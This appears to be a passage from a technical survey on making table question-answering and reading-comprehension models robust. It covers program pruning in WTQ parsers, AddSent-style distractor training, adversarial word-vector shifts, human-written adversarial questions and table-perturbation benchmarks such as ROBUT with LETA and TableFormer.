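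Krishnamurthy and colleagues described their training programs as the output of the search, many of them spurious. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *It was the training data pruning too!*, therefore expected the trained parser to produce spurious programs too, and were surprised that it produced so few. They looked at the training file and learned from Pasupat that it contained only programs that had passed the filter. Krishnamurthy and colleagues may have downloaded the file without noticing that it was pruned. When Mudrakarta and colleagues retrained the parser on the unpruned programs and changed no other setting, accuracy fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, a loss of about 300 correct answers on the 4,344 test questions.

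The new parser scored 36.3%, slightly below the 2015 one. Its design may still matter, and Mudrakarta and colleagues call the architectural changes essential too. The large loss without type constraints occurred in parsers trained on pruned programs, so the design and the pruning may depend on each other.

### A filter on labels

The altered tables never reached the parser. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained it to maximise

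Σᵢ log Σ P(z | qᵢ, Tᵢ), with the inner sum over all z in Zᵢ

where qᵢ is a question, Tᵢ is its table, Zᵢ is the list of candidate programs and P is the probability that the parser assigns to program z. Tᵢ is always the original Wikipedia table. Pruning changes Zᵢ, which serves as the label.

Suppose the parser gives the longest-time program a probability of 0.6 and the correct last-win program 0.2. If both are on the list, the inner sum is 0.8. Moving probability from one to the other leaves the sum unchanged, so training on this question does not favor the correct program. Pruning removes the longest-time program, which lowers the sum to 0.2, and training can then raise it only by making the correct program more likely.

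Pruning may also bring in correct programs that were missing. To save computation, Krishnamurthy and colleagues kept only the 100 shortest candidate programs for each question. When there are thousands of unpruned candidates, the 100 shortest may all be spurious, and removing wrong programs makes room for longer, correct ones. A higher limit might have recovered some of the seven points. Mudrakarta and colleagues did not retune the parser for unpruned data, though they expected retuning to help only slightly.

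The ablation probably also changed the set of training questions. A question that loses all its candidates has no program left to learn from, and this happened to 11.3% of the questions in Pasupat and Liang's sample. AllenNLP, a software library with a later version of the parser, leaves questions without candidates out of training but keeps them for validation. Mudrakarta and colleagues do not say how many questions each of their training sets contained. Losing a tenth of the data would normally lower accuracy, but dropping these questions would help if many of them had only spurious programs, which is possible. The seven-point difference may therefore be due partly to better programs and partly to the change in questions.

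### What the seven points say about augmentation

The result is indirect evidence for data augmentation. Altered tables with human answers help distinguish correct programs from spurious ones, and a parser trained with the spurious programs discarded answers more questions about new tables. The ablation does not test whether a network would learn the same thing from the altered tables as inputs.

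Mudrakarta and colleagues suggest, but do not test, adding each altered table to the training set with its human answer, for networks that learn directly from answers and have no list of programs to prune. At five tables per question, WTQ's 14,152 training questions would yield up to 70,760 extra examples. One wrong answer from a worker can make the filter delete every correct program for a question, whereas augmentation would only add one mislabelled example alongside several good ones. But the filter can permanently rule out a wrong program, while a network trained on the extra examples may still find another shortcut that fits them all. Later studies that trained on altered WTQ tables found both gains and losses.

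The ablation is even weaker evidence about robustness, because both percentages are clean accuracy. Mudrakarta and colleagues did not run either version of the parser on altered test tables, so there is no perturbed accuracy or robustness accuracy to compare. The pruned version might well do better on such a test, since a correct program computes a new answer when the table changes. The ordinary test already favours correct programs to some extent, because its tables do not appear in training and a coincidence like Japan's rank is unlikely to recur. But a first-row program gives the right answer on any test table with the leader at the top, and clean accuracy counts that answer as correct.

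### Cleaning the programs without human answers

Later work reached similar scores without paying people to answer questions about altered tables. In *Iterative Search for Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, Dasigi, Gardner and colleagues (2019) used nearly the same network as Krishnamurthy and colleagues but ranked candidate programs by how well they matched the words of the question. Fewer than 40 hand-written rules defined the matches, such as matching "average" with averaging. They trained the parser on the best-ranked candidates, used it to search for longer programs and trained it again on what it found. The final parsers averaged 43.9% on the test set.

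In one comparison, a parser trained only on their initial list of programs scored 42.2%, which suggests that human answers on altered tables are not the only way to avoid most of the loss. However, the gap between 42.2% and 36.3% does not measure the value of the word rules, because the parser's programs were in a different language from those in the ablation. The next round of training used 70.2% of the questions instead of 83.3%, yet development accuracy rose from 40.0% to 42.5%. This suggests that fewer questions with better programs can be more useful than a larger, noisier set.

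One of the word rules links "how many" to counting, although some "how many" questions require subtraction. Ranking programs by these rules can therefore remove one kind of spurious program while strengthening a shortcut based on wording. Altered tables with human answers don't have this bias, because when a question requires subtraction, a program that counts rows will usually give the wrong number on at least one of the tables.

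Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, also ran programs on other tables but replaced the workers with a vote among the programs. They took 40 other tables from the training set, rewrote the candidate programs to use those tables' column names and entries, and discarded programs whose results differed too much from the others'. For a parser that already limited spurious programs in other ways, WTQ accuracy rose from 44.4% in their own reproduction to 44.8%. The vote can only work if the correct programs agree with enough of the others. In a dataset of statements about coloured blocks, the vote for "There are 2 black blocks" gave the highest score to a program that checked for at least two.

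### Right answers from the wrong cells

A network can also compute an answer spuriously without writing out a full program. Cho, Amplayo and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Adversarial TableQA*, using about 36,000 questions on baseball statistics rather than WTQ. They generated the questions from 21 templates that baseball experts had written, and recorded which cells each answer required so that they could check a model's cell selection as well as its answer. They tested their own network, Neural Operator, alongside Pasupat and Liang's 2015 parser and Neural Programmer, a network that learns to choose table operations from answers alone.

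| Model | Correct answers | Exactly the right cells | Correct answers after value changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Programmer | 32.4% | 22.9% | 31.2% |
| Pasupat and Liang's parser | 64.4% | 58.4% | 62.6% |
| Neural Operator | 80.3% | 72.3% | 80.1% |

Neural Programmer answered 32.4% of questions correctly but selected exactly the right cells for only 22.9%. At least 9.5 points of its accuracy, or 29% of its correct answers, therefore came from a wrong set of cells. The corresponding gap for Neural Operator is 8 points, which Cho and colleagues describe as minimal, although it is wider than the older parser's 6. It is about 10% of Neural Operator's correct answers, a much smaller share than Neural Programmer's 29%.

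Many answers in the baseball data are 0, so a model can be right by reading a 0 from an irrelevant cell. Cho and colleagues made such lucky answers less likely by changing values that did not affect the correct answer. Neural Programmer's accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points (3.7% of its original level), and Neural Operator's fell by 0.2 points (0.25% of its original level).

The drops look small partly because the changes affected only 12% of the test set. If the scores cover the whole set and all the losses fell on altered questions, accuracy on those questions dropped by about 10 points for Neural Programmer, 15 for Pasupat and Liang's parser and just under 2 for Neural Operator. In a separate test, Cho and colleagues changed the operation in 70% of the questions, for example from a maximum to a sum, and updated the answers. No model's accuracy fell by more than 0.4 points.

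Neural Operator had an advantage in training because Cho and colleagues gave it the correct cells as well as the correct answers, and its loss function penalised errors in both. Adding the penalty for cells raised its accuracy by a relative 47%, which implies a score of about 55% without it. Like pruning, this supervision provides more information during training about how to reach an answer, but it needs no altered tables. Someone who understands the question can mark the cells without knowing a programming language. But the marks do not specify the operation, so a network can select the right cells and still add them up when it should count them.

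Cho and colleagues did not report how Neural Operator performed under the value changes when trained without cell labels, so its small drop could come from the labels, the network's design or both. All the questions came from the same 21 templates, so the test is weak evidence of performance on questions as varied as those in WTQ.

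## Training on altered passages: tests with the same distractor and with a changed one

Researchers trained reading models on altered passages and then tested them on passages altered in a different way. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2021. The models had at most a few hundred million parameters and answered by selecting a span of the passage, so their scores are of historical interest, but later studies of large language models use the same design.

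### How AddSent writes a distractor

Jia and Liang wrote a program called AddSent that makes decoy sentences, or distractors, in four steps. Their example is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Alter the question. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and replaces names and numbers with similar ones. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
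2. Choose a fake answer. The program sorts the correct answer into one of 26 types, each with a single fake answer. For this type it is "Central Park".
3. Turn the two into a statement. About 50 hand-written rules produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Correct the statement. Five paid workers edit it, and three more remove versions that are ungrammatical or conflict with the correct answer.

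AddSent then tries each surviving sentence at the end of the passage and keeps the one that makes the tested model answer worst. A simpler version, AddOneSent, picks one at random. Across sixteen models, AddSent cut the average F1 score from 75.4% to 36.4%. People scored 92.6% on the original passages and 89.2% with AddOneSent's distractors, so these sentences rarely mislead people.

### Retraining BiDAF

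Jia and Liang used only the first three steps because running all four on the whole training set would have cost too much. This gave them one raw, sometimes ungrammatical distractor per question, always at the end of the passage and always with a fake answer from the fixed list. They trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the original and altered passages together, and a second on the originals alone.

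They also wrote a variant of the test, AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the start of the passage and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" when the answer is a person. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

| Test | Trained on originals | Trained on originals and distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
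| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Augmentation raised the AddSent score by 35.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.7, but it raised the AddSentMod score by just 4.9. A model that had learned to check which person or company a sentence is about would have resisted both kinds of distractor. Jia and Liang therefore suspected that BiDAF was ignoring the last sentence and had learned to reject the usual fake answers.

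### Varying the position and the fake answer

AddSentMod changes two things at once, so its result does not show which of them undid the training. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested them separately. Their model was a stronger relative of BiDAF that used ELMo, an early pretrained language model. They also wrote AddSentDiverse, which inserts the distractor at a random place in the passage and draws the fake answer at random from real SQuAD answers of the same type. Altered copies made up 20% of the training data. These are the F1 scores in per cent:

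| Test | Originals only | With AddSent copies | With AddSentDiverse copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 84.7 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| AddSent (distractor at the end) | 42.5 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| Distractor at the start | 41.5 | 52.0 | 77.5 |
| Distractor at a random place | 40.5 | 59.0 | 76.0 |
| AddSentMod (start, other fake answers) | 42.0 | 46.9 | 77.1 |

Moving the distractor to the start lowered the score of the model trained on AddSent copies by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1. Position was therefore the main cue. The model may have discounted last sentences that closely resembled the question. It can't simply have ignored every last sentence, because some SQuAD answers are there and its clean accuracy fell by less than a point. When the distractor was placed at random, the model took 77% of its wrong answers from it.

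Training on AddSentDiverse copies brought all four distractor scores to between 76% and 78%. Scores were 2.6 points lower on AddSent itself and 0.3 points lower on original passages than after training on AddSent copies.

Further runs confirmed that the protection depended closely on where the distractor had been placed in training. A model trained with the distractor always first scored 79.8% when it was first in the test and 60.2% when it was last. A model trained with it always last scored 79.5% when it was last and 52.0% when it was first. Wang and Bansal attributed these results to how often a distractor had appeared at each position in training, counting from either end of the passage. By that reasoning, training with the distractor as the sixth sentence should mainly protect against distractors at the end, since SQuAD passages are short. The model they trained this way scored 77.7%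 with the distractor at the end and 64.4% with it at the start.

Changing the fake answers mattered less. A model trained with the fixed list lost 3.7 points when the test used other fake answers, while a model trained with varied ones lost 0.4 points.

After AddSentDiverse training, no variant remained much harder than the others, but the model scored at least 6 points lower on each of them than on the original passages. Wang and Bansal suspected that the model could not recognise antonyms, because words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts and so get similar representations. For each word in the question and passage, they added two signals showing whether the other text contained a WordNet synonym or antonym of that word. With these signals and AddSentDiverse copies in training, the model scored 84.5% on original passages and 78.9% on AddSent.

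They argue that the signals help only alongside altered training data. That is true of clean accuracy, which rose by 1.0 point with the altered copies and not at all without them. But on AddSent, the signals added 2.0 points with the copies and 2.2 points without. AddSent also takes its antonyms from WordNet, so part of the benefit may come from giving the model the same resource used to build the test.

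Of this model's remaining errors on AddSent, 88 were on questions it had also missed without a distractor. In another 46, it chose words from the distractor, mostly where AddSent had swapped a name or produced a malformed sentence that did answer the question.

All of these tests add a single sentence written by AddSent's rules. AddSentDiverse places distractors throughout the passage, so a model trained on it has already seen distractors at the start, while a model trained on AddSent copies has not. The 77.1% on AddSentMod therefore shows resistance to a wider range of changes seen in training, but doesn't show whether the model resists kinds it hasn't seen.

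### Shifting word vectors instead of adding sentences

A different form of adversarial training needs no distractors. A network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, shifted these vectors in the direction that most increased BERT's loss. If x stands for the vectors of a question and passage, and g for the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction of steepest increase, the shift is

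r = ε g / ‖g‖

where ε sets its size. For SQuAD they set ε to 1% of the length of x. BERT then trained on the sum of the loss at x and the loss at x + r. This is a one-step approximation of the worst-case training described earlier, with a fresh shift for every batch. The shifted vectors usually match no real word, so there is no altered passage for a person to read.

Scores on the unaltered test questions rose. On SQuAD, the smaller version of BERT went from 88.7% to 90.2% F1 and the larger from 91.4% to 92.2%. Adding a related method that needs no correct answers, and applying it to unanswerable questions from a later edition of SQuAD, raised the larger model's score to 92.4%. On RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from Chinese school English exams, accuracy rose by 1.9 points for both models.

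The best SQuAD model improved from 61.0% to 63.5% on AddSent and from 71.1% to 72.5% on AddOneSent. Yang and colleagues attribute this mostly to the model's better reading of ordinary passages. The error rates support this explanation, since the method closed about 12% of the gap to a perfect score on clean questions but only 6% on AddSent and 5% on AddOneSent.

The gains on clean data were largest for questions and passages with many rare words, where F1 on the later edition of SQuAD rose by 2.2 points, compared with 0.9 where rare words were scarcest. Yang and colleagues suggest that the shifts improve the vectors of words that BERT has seldom seen. Distractors are a different problem because they are misleading sentences made of ordinary words. Replacing the model with BERT helped more against them than shifting BERT's vectors did. Before any adversarial training, BERT scored 61.0% on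 AddSent, which was 18.5 points above Wang and Bansal's unaugmented model but well below the same model after AddSentDiverse training.

### Fine-tuning on a few hundred distractors

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used altered examples to diagnose why a model fails. They took a model trained on ordinary data, fine-tuned it on a small number of altered examples, and then repeated both the clean and the altered tests. If the model does well on both afterwards, the original data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model probably can't handle the alteration. A fall in clean accuracy suggests that the altered examples contain a pattern that conflicts with the original data.

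After training on 400 examples with distractors, BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap between its clean and altered scores, but its clean performance dropped by 7%. QANet, another reading model, behaved similarly. Liu and colleagues also suspect that the models learned to use the distractor's fixed position at the end of the passage. The clean loss was much larger than the 0.7 points Jia and Liang found, probably because they kept all the original questions in training.

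A model may recover quickly on an altered test without learning the skill the test is named after. In natural language inference, one model closed the whole gap on a test of numerical reasoning after training on just 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three rules based on the phrases "more than" and "less than" classify 82% of that test correctly.

Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, checked the position explanation by shuffling the sentences of the altered passages. They used ELECTRA-small, a compact pretrained model, and compared three ways of choosing the extra training examples: at random, only those with distractors, and those on which the model's score varied most during training. They also tested on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions from other sources. The F1 scores, in per cent, were:

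| Extra training | Original SQuAD | Distractor at the end | Same passages, shuffled | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 random examples | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 700 with distractors | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 most variable | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

When the sentences were in a new order, the gain from training on random examples fell from 10.3 points to 4.9, and the gain from training on the most variable examples fell from 12.4 to 7.0. Position therefore accounts for only part of the improvement. Chen and Tanrikulu drew their training examples from the 1,787 questions they tested on and mention no held-out portion, so some of the remaining gain may come from memorizing particular questions. TriviaQA does not have this problem, and every version did worse on it, by 1.8 to 4.5 points.

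*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reported the same trade-off with tables. On *INFOTABS*, a dataset for judging statements about tables, fine-tuning on 100 to 300 altered examples raised scores on altered tests and lowered them on the original ones.

A larger model may avoid losing accuracy on ordinary questions, but the evidence is weak. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of ELECTRA on a mixture of 80% ordinary questions and 20% AddSent questions. The small model's exact match, the share of its answers identical to a correct one, rose from 54.0% to 66.6% on AddSent but fell from 78.2% to 62.9% on SQuAD. The larger model, with eight times as many parameters, rose from 68.9% to 88.4% on AddSent and from 85.5% to 90.0% on SQuAD. However, their description of the training data lists 10,570 ordinary questions, the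 same number as in the SQuAD development set they tested on, and AddSent builds its distractors from that set. The larger model may therefore have been trained on test questions. They also did not test either model with the distractor in a different position.

### Questions that people write to fool a model

People can attack a model in more ways than a script with 50 rules can. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) paid workers to write questions about 10,000 Wikipedia passages and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group earned a bonus for each question that BERT answered wrongly, another for each that ELECTRA answered wrongly, and the third wrote questions without a model. The workers wrote new questions instead of altering existing examples, but the study tests a similar idea, that training on examples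 chosen to make a model fail will reduce its reliance on shortcuts.

Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of 11,330 questions each, with the same number for each passage. The first contained questions from the BERT group that had fooled the model, the second was drawn from all of that group's questions, and the third came from the workers who had no model. They added each set to 23,100 existing questions and trained RoBERTa. The table gives exact-match scores in per cent, and the last two columns are averages over the test sets.

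| Added questions | Original test | Three adversarial sets from earlier work | Twelve other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 72.6 | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| All attempts to fool BERT | 72.8 | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Ordinary questions | 73.0 | 28.7 | 47.7 |

Training on adversarial questions greatly improved scores on other adversarial questions and lowered the score on the original test by less than a point. On the twelve other datasets, training on ordinary questions worked best. Adding only the questions that had fooled BERT lowered RoBERTa's score on ten of the twelve, compared with adding no questions. For ELECTRA, however, the advantage of adversarial questions on adversarial sets was no longer statistically significant once the training data included the original questions.

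Random assignment rules out the possibility that different kinds of people chose to write each set. The most likely cause is the bonus, which changed what people asked about. Only 50 of the test questions that fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 in the matching ordinary set. In samples of 100 questions, 18 of the attempts to fool BERT needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the ordinary questions. This is consistent with the results on DROP, the main exception among the twelve datasets. DROP requires calculation, and its makers had also asked workers to fool a model. RoBERTa scored 46.5% on DROP when trained on all the attempts to fool BERT and 40.2% when trained on ordinary questions.

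### Searching for the right mixture of changes

A training set can also combine several scripted changes in varying proportions. Maharana and Bansal (2020), in *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, started with an equal mixture of six changes. Four added distractors in different ways, one reworded the question and one replaced words around the answer with synonyms. They used RoBERTa and SQuAD 2.0, in which some questions have no answer in the passage. In a separate run they trained a model on AddSentDiverse copies alone, so it had not seen the other changes in the table. Scores are F1 in per cent, and a dash means they report no score.

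| Test | Originals only | Equal mixture of six | One random distractor only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 81.2 | 78.8 | – |
| One distractor | 65.5 | 68.0 | – |
| Two distractors | 45.3 | 79.4 | 76.5 |
| Correct answer repeated in a distractor | 68.9 | 80.2 | – |
| Distractor added, answer sentence removed | 77.8 | 91.4 | 70.9 |
| Question reworded | 43.7 | 60.9 | 45.2 |
| Answer sentence reworded | 72.0 | 76.4 | 77.3 |

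Training on the equal mixture raised every score on altered passages but lowered the score on original passages by 2.3 points. After this training, passages with two distractors were easier than passages with one, a puzzling result that Maharana and Bansal do not explain.

The last column shows how well the training carried over to other kinds of change. Training with single distractors helped greatly with two distractors and somewhat with synonyms, but barely with reworded questions. When the passage contained a distractor and no real answer, the score fell by 6.8 points. Maharana and Bansal conclude that removing the real answer made the model easier to distract. The model may have learned to choose the better of two candidate sentences, which doesn't help when the right one is missing. A model trained on this kind of change scored 91.4%.

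To avoid the clean loss, they let a program choose the mixture. A policy in their system sets the probability of applying each change or combination of changes. The program tries a policy, trains the model on the resulting data, scores it on a development set and uses the score to pick the next policy. They compared a search by reinforcement learning, which took more than 1,000 rounds, with a Bayesian search, which estimates from past results which policy is worth trying next and took 100. Besides SQuAD, they tested models trained on SQuAD against NewsQA, which has questions about CNN articles, and TriviaQA. The test scores, again F1 in per cent, were:

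| Training mixture | SQuAD | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 80.6 | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| Equal mixture of six | 78.4 | 46.3 | 37.8 |
| Reinforcement learning search | 81.1 | 46.8 | 37.9 |
| Bayesian search | 80.9 | 49.0 | 41.0 |

The Bayesian search gained 4 points on NewsQA and 5 on TriviaQA, the largest out-of-distribution improvements from scripted changes in any of these studies. Gains were smaller, at 1.5 to 2.2 points, on German, Russian and Turkish questions that a program had first translated into English. But each target had a separate search, and the searches for NewsQA and TriviaQA used labelled questions from those datasets to score their policies. The results show that a helpful mixture exists for each target, but not that developers could find it without examples from the new source, or that one model could get the best score on every target. The equal mixture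 needed no such search, but its effect on NewsQA was inconsistent, with a gain of 1.4 points on the test questions and a loss of 0.1 on the validation questions.

The policy that the Bayesian search chose for SQuAD itself used three changes and never used two distractors, while its policy for TriviaQA used all twelve available changes and combinations. Doubling or tripling the number of altered copies moved the NewsQA validation score by only about 0.1 points in either direction.

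Resistance to distractors carried over to new text. Adding distractors to NewsQA passages lowered the score of a model trained on unaltered SQuAD questions by 6 points. A model trained on altered SQuAD questions, with a policy chosen for NewsQA, lost at most about 1 point.

### What varying the changes buys

Random positions and varied fake answers are easy to add to a script, and they extended the defence from one template to a family of distractors. In Wang and Bansal's comparison, they raised the score on AddSentMod by 30 points and lowered clean accuracy by a further 0.3 points. The gain came from removing cues that the augmentation itself had introduced, since nothing in the original SQuAD marked the last sentence as a likely decoy.

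Variety along those two dimensions did little to prepare models for other kinds of change. A model that has learned to reject a misleading sentence may still fail to recognise a reworded question, much as the linear model in the theory section learned nothing about features the editor had left alone. Training on scripted distractors also did not reliably improve reading of text from other sources. TriviaQA scores fell after fine-tuning on a few hundred distractors and rose substantially only when a search had access to TriviaQA questions. Ordinary passages seldom contain a sentence written to imitate the question, so the ability to reject one may rarely help.

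## Training on altered tables that keep the answer: tests against human-made changes

In the WTQ ablation, altered tables were used only to help prune wrong programs. Zhao and colleagues instead trained table models directly on altered tables and questions, then tested the models on ROBUT, where people made more than half of the changes. A script tends to leave the same cue in everything it alters (AddSent, for example, always put its distractor last), so changes made by people are a harder test of what a model has learned from scripted ones.

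### Ten kinds of change

ROBUT uses the development sets of WTQ, SQA and WikiSQL, a set of 80,654 simpler questions about 24,241 Wikipedia tables. Fifteen graduate students worked on it for about 30 days. The ten kinds of change are:

- **Headers:** replace column names with synonyms ("runner-up" becomes "second place") or with abbreviations.
- **Contents:** shuffle the rows, shuffle the columns, split a column ("Score" becomes "Home Team Score" and "Away Team Score"), hide a column that a reader can infer from another, or add a column from a related table.
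- **Questions:** reword the key terms or restructure the whole sentence.
- **Mixed:** combine two or three changes of different sorts.

Only the question changes are strictly adversarial. While rewording a question, the students could see the answers of TaBERT, a small table model, and had to find a wording that changed its answer.

Zhao and colleagues describe the benchmark as 143,477 human-annotated pairs, each with one question before and after a change. Their counts for the separate test sets total 138,149, including 12,036 unaltered questions. Of the remaining 126,113 pairs, 52,601 (42%) are random row or column shuffles, which need no human author. Random shuffles are also milder than the worst-case orderings a search can find.

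Before any augmentation, every model lost accuracy on WTQ under every kind of change. TAPEX, which generates its answers as text, fell from 56.9% to 45.7% when the table rows were shuffled. GPT-3, given two examples in its prompt, fell less, from 42.9% to 38.5% on a sample of 200 questions, but was still less accurate than TAPEX on shuffled tables. Because GPT-3's accuracy dropped less, Zhao and colleagues used it to write training data for smaller models.

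### LETA and RTA

Zhao and colleagues' method, LETA, gives a language model a few solved examples of one kind of change, with explanations, and prompts it for a new one. The prompt for header changes has ten examples, each with a table's header and first two rows. In one, "Venue" becomes "stadium" and "Competition" becomes "Game". The prompts for splitting and hiding columns have eight examples. To add a column, LETA uses a search program to find three related tables, and then Codex, a model trained on code, picks one or two columns from them. Questions are reworded in five ways, one of which replaces phrases such as "how many", and each way has five to eight examples. A simple script shuffles the rows and columns. Zhao and colleagues ran the whole process three times to get more varied copies.

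For comparison they built RTA, which alters headers and contents by fixed rules and rewords questions with BERT-Attack, a program that swaps individual words. They then trained TAPAS and TAPEX on the original examples plus the copies from one method or the other. These are the accuracies on WTQ, in per cent:

| Test | TAPEX | TAPEX + RTA | TAPEX + LETA | TAPAS | TAPAS + RTA | TAPAS + LETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
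| Original questions and tables | 57.3 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 48.3 | 45.3 | 46.5 |
| Synonyms in headers | 48.4 | 51.0 | 52.5 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 42.4 |
| Abbreviations in headers | 44.3 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 35.1 | 38.9 | 40.7 |
| Shuffled rows | 45.7 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Shuffled columns | 48.5 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 43.8 | 43.6 |
| Split column | 47.8 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 42.5 | 44.2 | 46.3 |
| Hidden column | 54.4 | 54.3 | 54.6 | 45.2 | 45.4 | 45.6 |
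| Added column | 50.4 | 53.1 | 54.2 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 47.9 |
| Reworded terms | 49.2 | 51.0 | 52.4 | 38.6 | 41.0 | 43.1 |
| Restructured question | 49.5 | 50.7 | 52.9 | 41.1 | 41.7 | 43.6 |
| Mixed | 39.5 | 41.0 | 42.3 | 32.0 | 33.1 | 35.2 |

LETA raised every score on altered data, by an average of 3.1 points for TAPEX and 2.7 for TAPAS, but lowered accuracy on clean data by about 2 points for both. RTA raised the altered-data scores less and lowered clean accuracy more. The smallest gain, 0.2 points for TAPEX on hidden columns, is one more correct answer on a test of 425 questions.

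### How much of the narrower gap is a gain

Training with LETA narrowed the gap between TAPEX's accuracy on the original tables and its accuracy on tables with shuffled rows from 11.6 points to 7.1. Of that 4.5-point change, 2.5 points came from higher accuracy on the shuffled tables and 2.0 from lower accuracy on the originals. For TAPAS, the gap narrowed from 7.7 points to 4.3, but more than half of that change came from a 1.8-point drop in accuracy on the original tables, while accuracy on the shuffled tables rose by 1.6 points.

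The split is approximate because the two scores cover slightly different sets of questions. The shuffled test leaves out questions about row position. Before augmentation, TAPEX scored 56.9% on the original versions of the remaining questions and 57.3% on the full development set, while TAPAS scored 48.0% and 48.3%. Zhao and colleagues do not report clean accuracy on the smaller set after training, or robustness accuracy for the augmented models.

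LETA recovered a larger share of the accuracy lost to header and question changes than of the accuracy lost to shuffled rows and columns. Abbreviated headers had lowered TAPEX's accuracy from 50.4% to 44.3% on the same questions, and LETA raised it to 50.0%, recovering 93% of the loss. TAPEX recovered between 58% and 69% of its loss for synonyms in headers and both kinds of question change, compared with 22% for shuffled rows and 27% for shuffled columns. TAPAS recovered 56% to 67% for header and question changes, 22% for shuffled rows and 34% for shuffled columns.

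This is surprising because the same kind of script produced the training and test shuffles, while people wrote the test's headers and questions, so the shuffles should have been the easiest change to prepare for. One possible reason is that a model can learn a new abbreviation as vocabulary, whereas row order affects how every table is presented to it. TAPEX reads the cells as one long sequence, and TAPAS attaches row and column numbers to each word.

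### Limits of the test

Every kind of change in the test also appeared in training, and the mixed test only combines them. Zhao and colleagues did not leave one kind out of training to see whether resistance to the other nine would carry over to it, and they did not test the augmented models on questions from another source.

The test data also influenced the training data. LETA's ten header examples came from the human-made changes in the benchmark, and Zhao and colleagues identified the five kinds of rewording by studying the students' questions. They do not say whether they left the examples out of the test. Ten headers among thousands would barely change a score directly, but they show the language model how headers were renamed in the test. RTA had no such examples, so part of LETA's lead may come from them. The two methods' scores differ by at most 0.2 points where both relied on a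 shuffling script, while LETA leads by 0.2 to 2.2 points elsewhere.

For most kinds of change, two evaluators rated 100 human-made and 100 generated examples from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of examples with an average rating of at least 4, and the approximate cost of 100 examples.

| Change | Rated 4 or more, human | Rated 4 or more, LETA | Cost, human | Cost, LETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in headers | 95.5% | 90.0% | $60 | $1.50 |
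| Abbreviations in headers | 90.5% | 82.5% | $60 | $1.50 |
| Split column | 90.0% | 63.5% | $100 | $6.00 |
| Hidden column | 91.5% | 69.0% | $60 | $6.00 |
| Added column | 92.0% | 70.0% | $30 | $8.50 |
| Reworded terms | 96.0% | 90.0% | $80 | $1.50 |
| Restructured question | 94.0% | 92.0% | $80 | $1.50 |

LETA was weakest at changing table contents. Some of its errors changed the answer, as when it rewrote a question about districts created "in the 1900's" as one about the nineteenth century. Split columns had the worst ratings, but TAPEX still improved by 3.5 points on them.

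### Taking row order out of the model

If row order causes trouble because of how a model receives the table, a developer can change the model instead of the data. TableFormer, which Yang and colleagues built from TAPAS, has no row or column numbers, and it restarts the count of word positions in every cell. A network of this type computes a score for every pair of words, which determines how much one word's representation draws on the other's. TableFormer adds a term to that score:

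score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + b(i, j)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors computed from words i and j, and d is their length. The added term b(i, j) is one of 13 learned numbers, chosen according to the relation between the two words, such as "same row" or "cell to its column header". In the Olympics table, "Greece" and "2004" share a row wherever that row appears, so shuffling the rows doesn't change any of the scores.

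Without augmentation, TableFormer lost 0.1 points on ROBUT's WTQ questions when the rows were shuffled and 0.2 points when the columns were shuffled. A few answers still changed, and its robustness accuracy on shuffled rows was 97.0%. Long tables may explain this, because shuffling changes which rows are cut off when a table exceeds the model's input limit.

The protection did not extend to the other eight kinds of change, where TableFormer's losses were within 1.4 points of TAPAS's, slightly smaller on five and larger on three. When the test added a column, TableFormer lost 3.2 points and TAPAS 1.8. Nothing in TableFormer's design helps it recognize, for example, that "second place" means "runner-up".

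Yang and colleagues also compared TableFormer with TAPAS trained on shuffled copies. All the models in this comparison are the smaller versions, and the test is SQA:

| Model | Original tables | Shuffled tables | Predictions that switched between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 61.1% | 57.4% | 14.0% |
| TAPAS, 1 shuffled version of each table | 63.4% | 63.4% | 9.9% |
| TAPAS, 2 versions | 64.6% | 64.5% | 8.4% |
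| TAPAS, 4 versions | 65.1% | 65.0% | 8.1% |
| TAPAS, 8 versions | 65.1% | 64.3% | 7.2% |
| TAPAS, 16 versions | 62.4% | 62.2% | 7.0% |
| TableFormer | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.1% |

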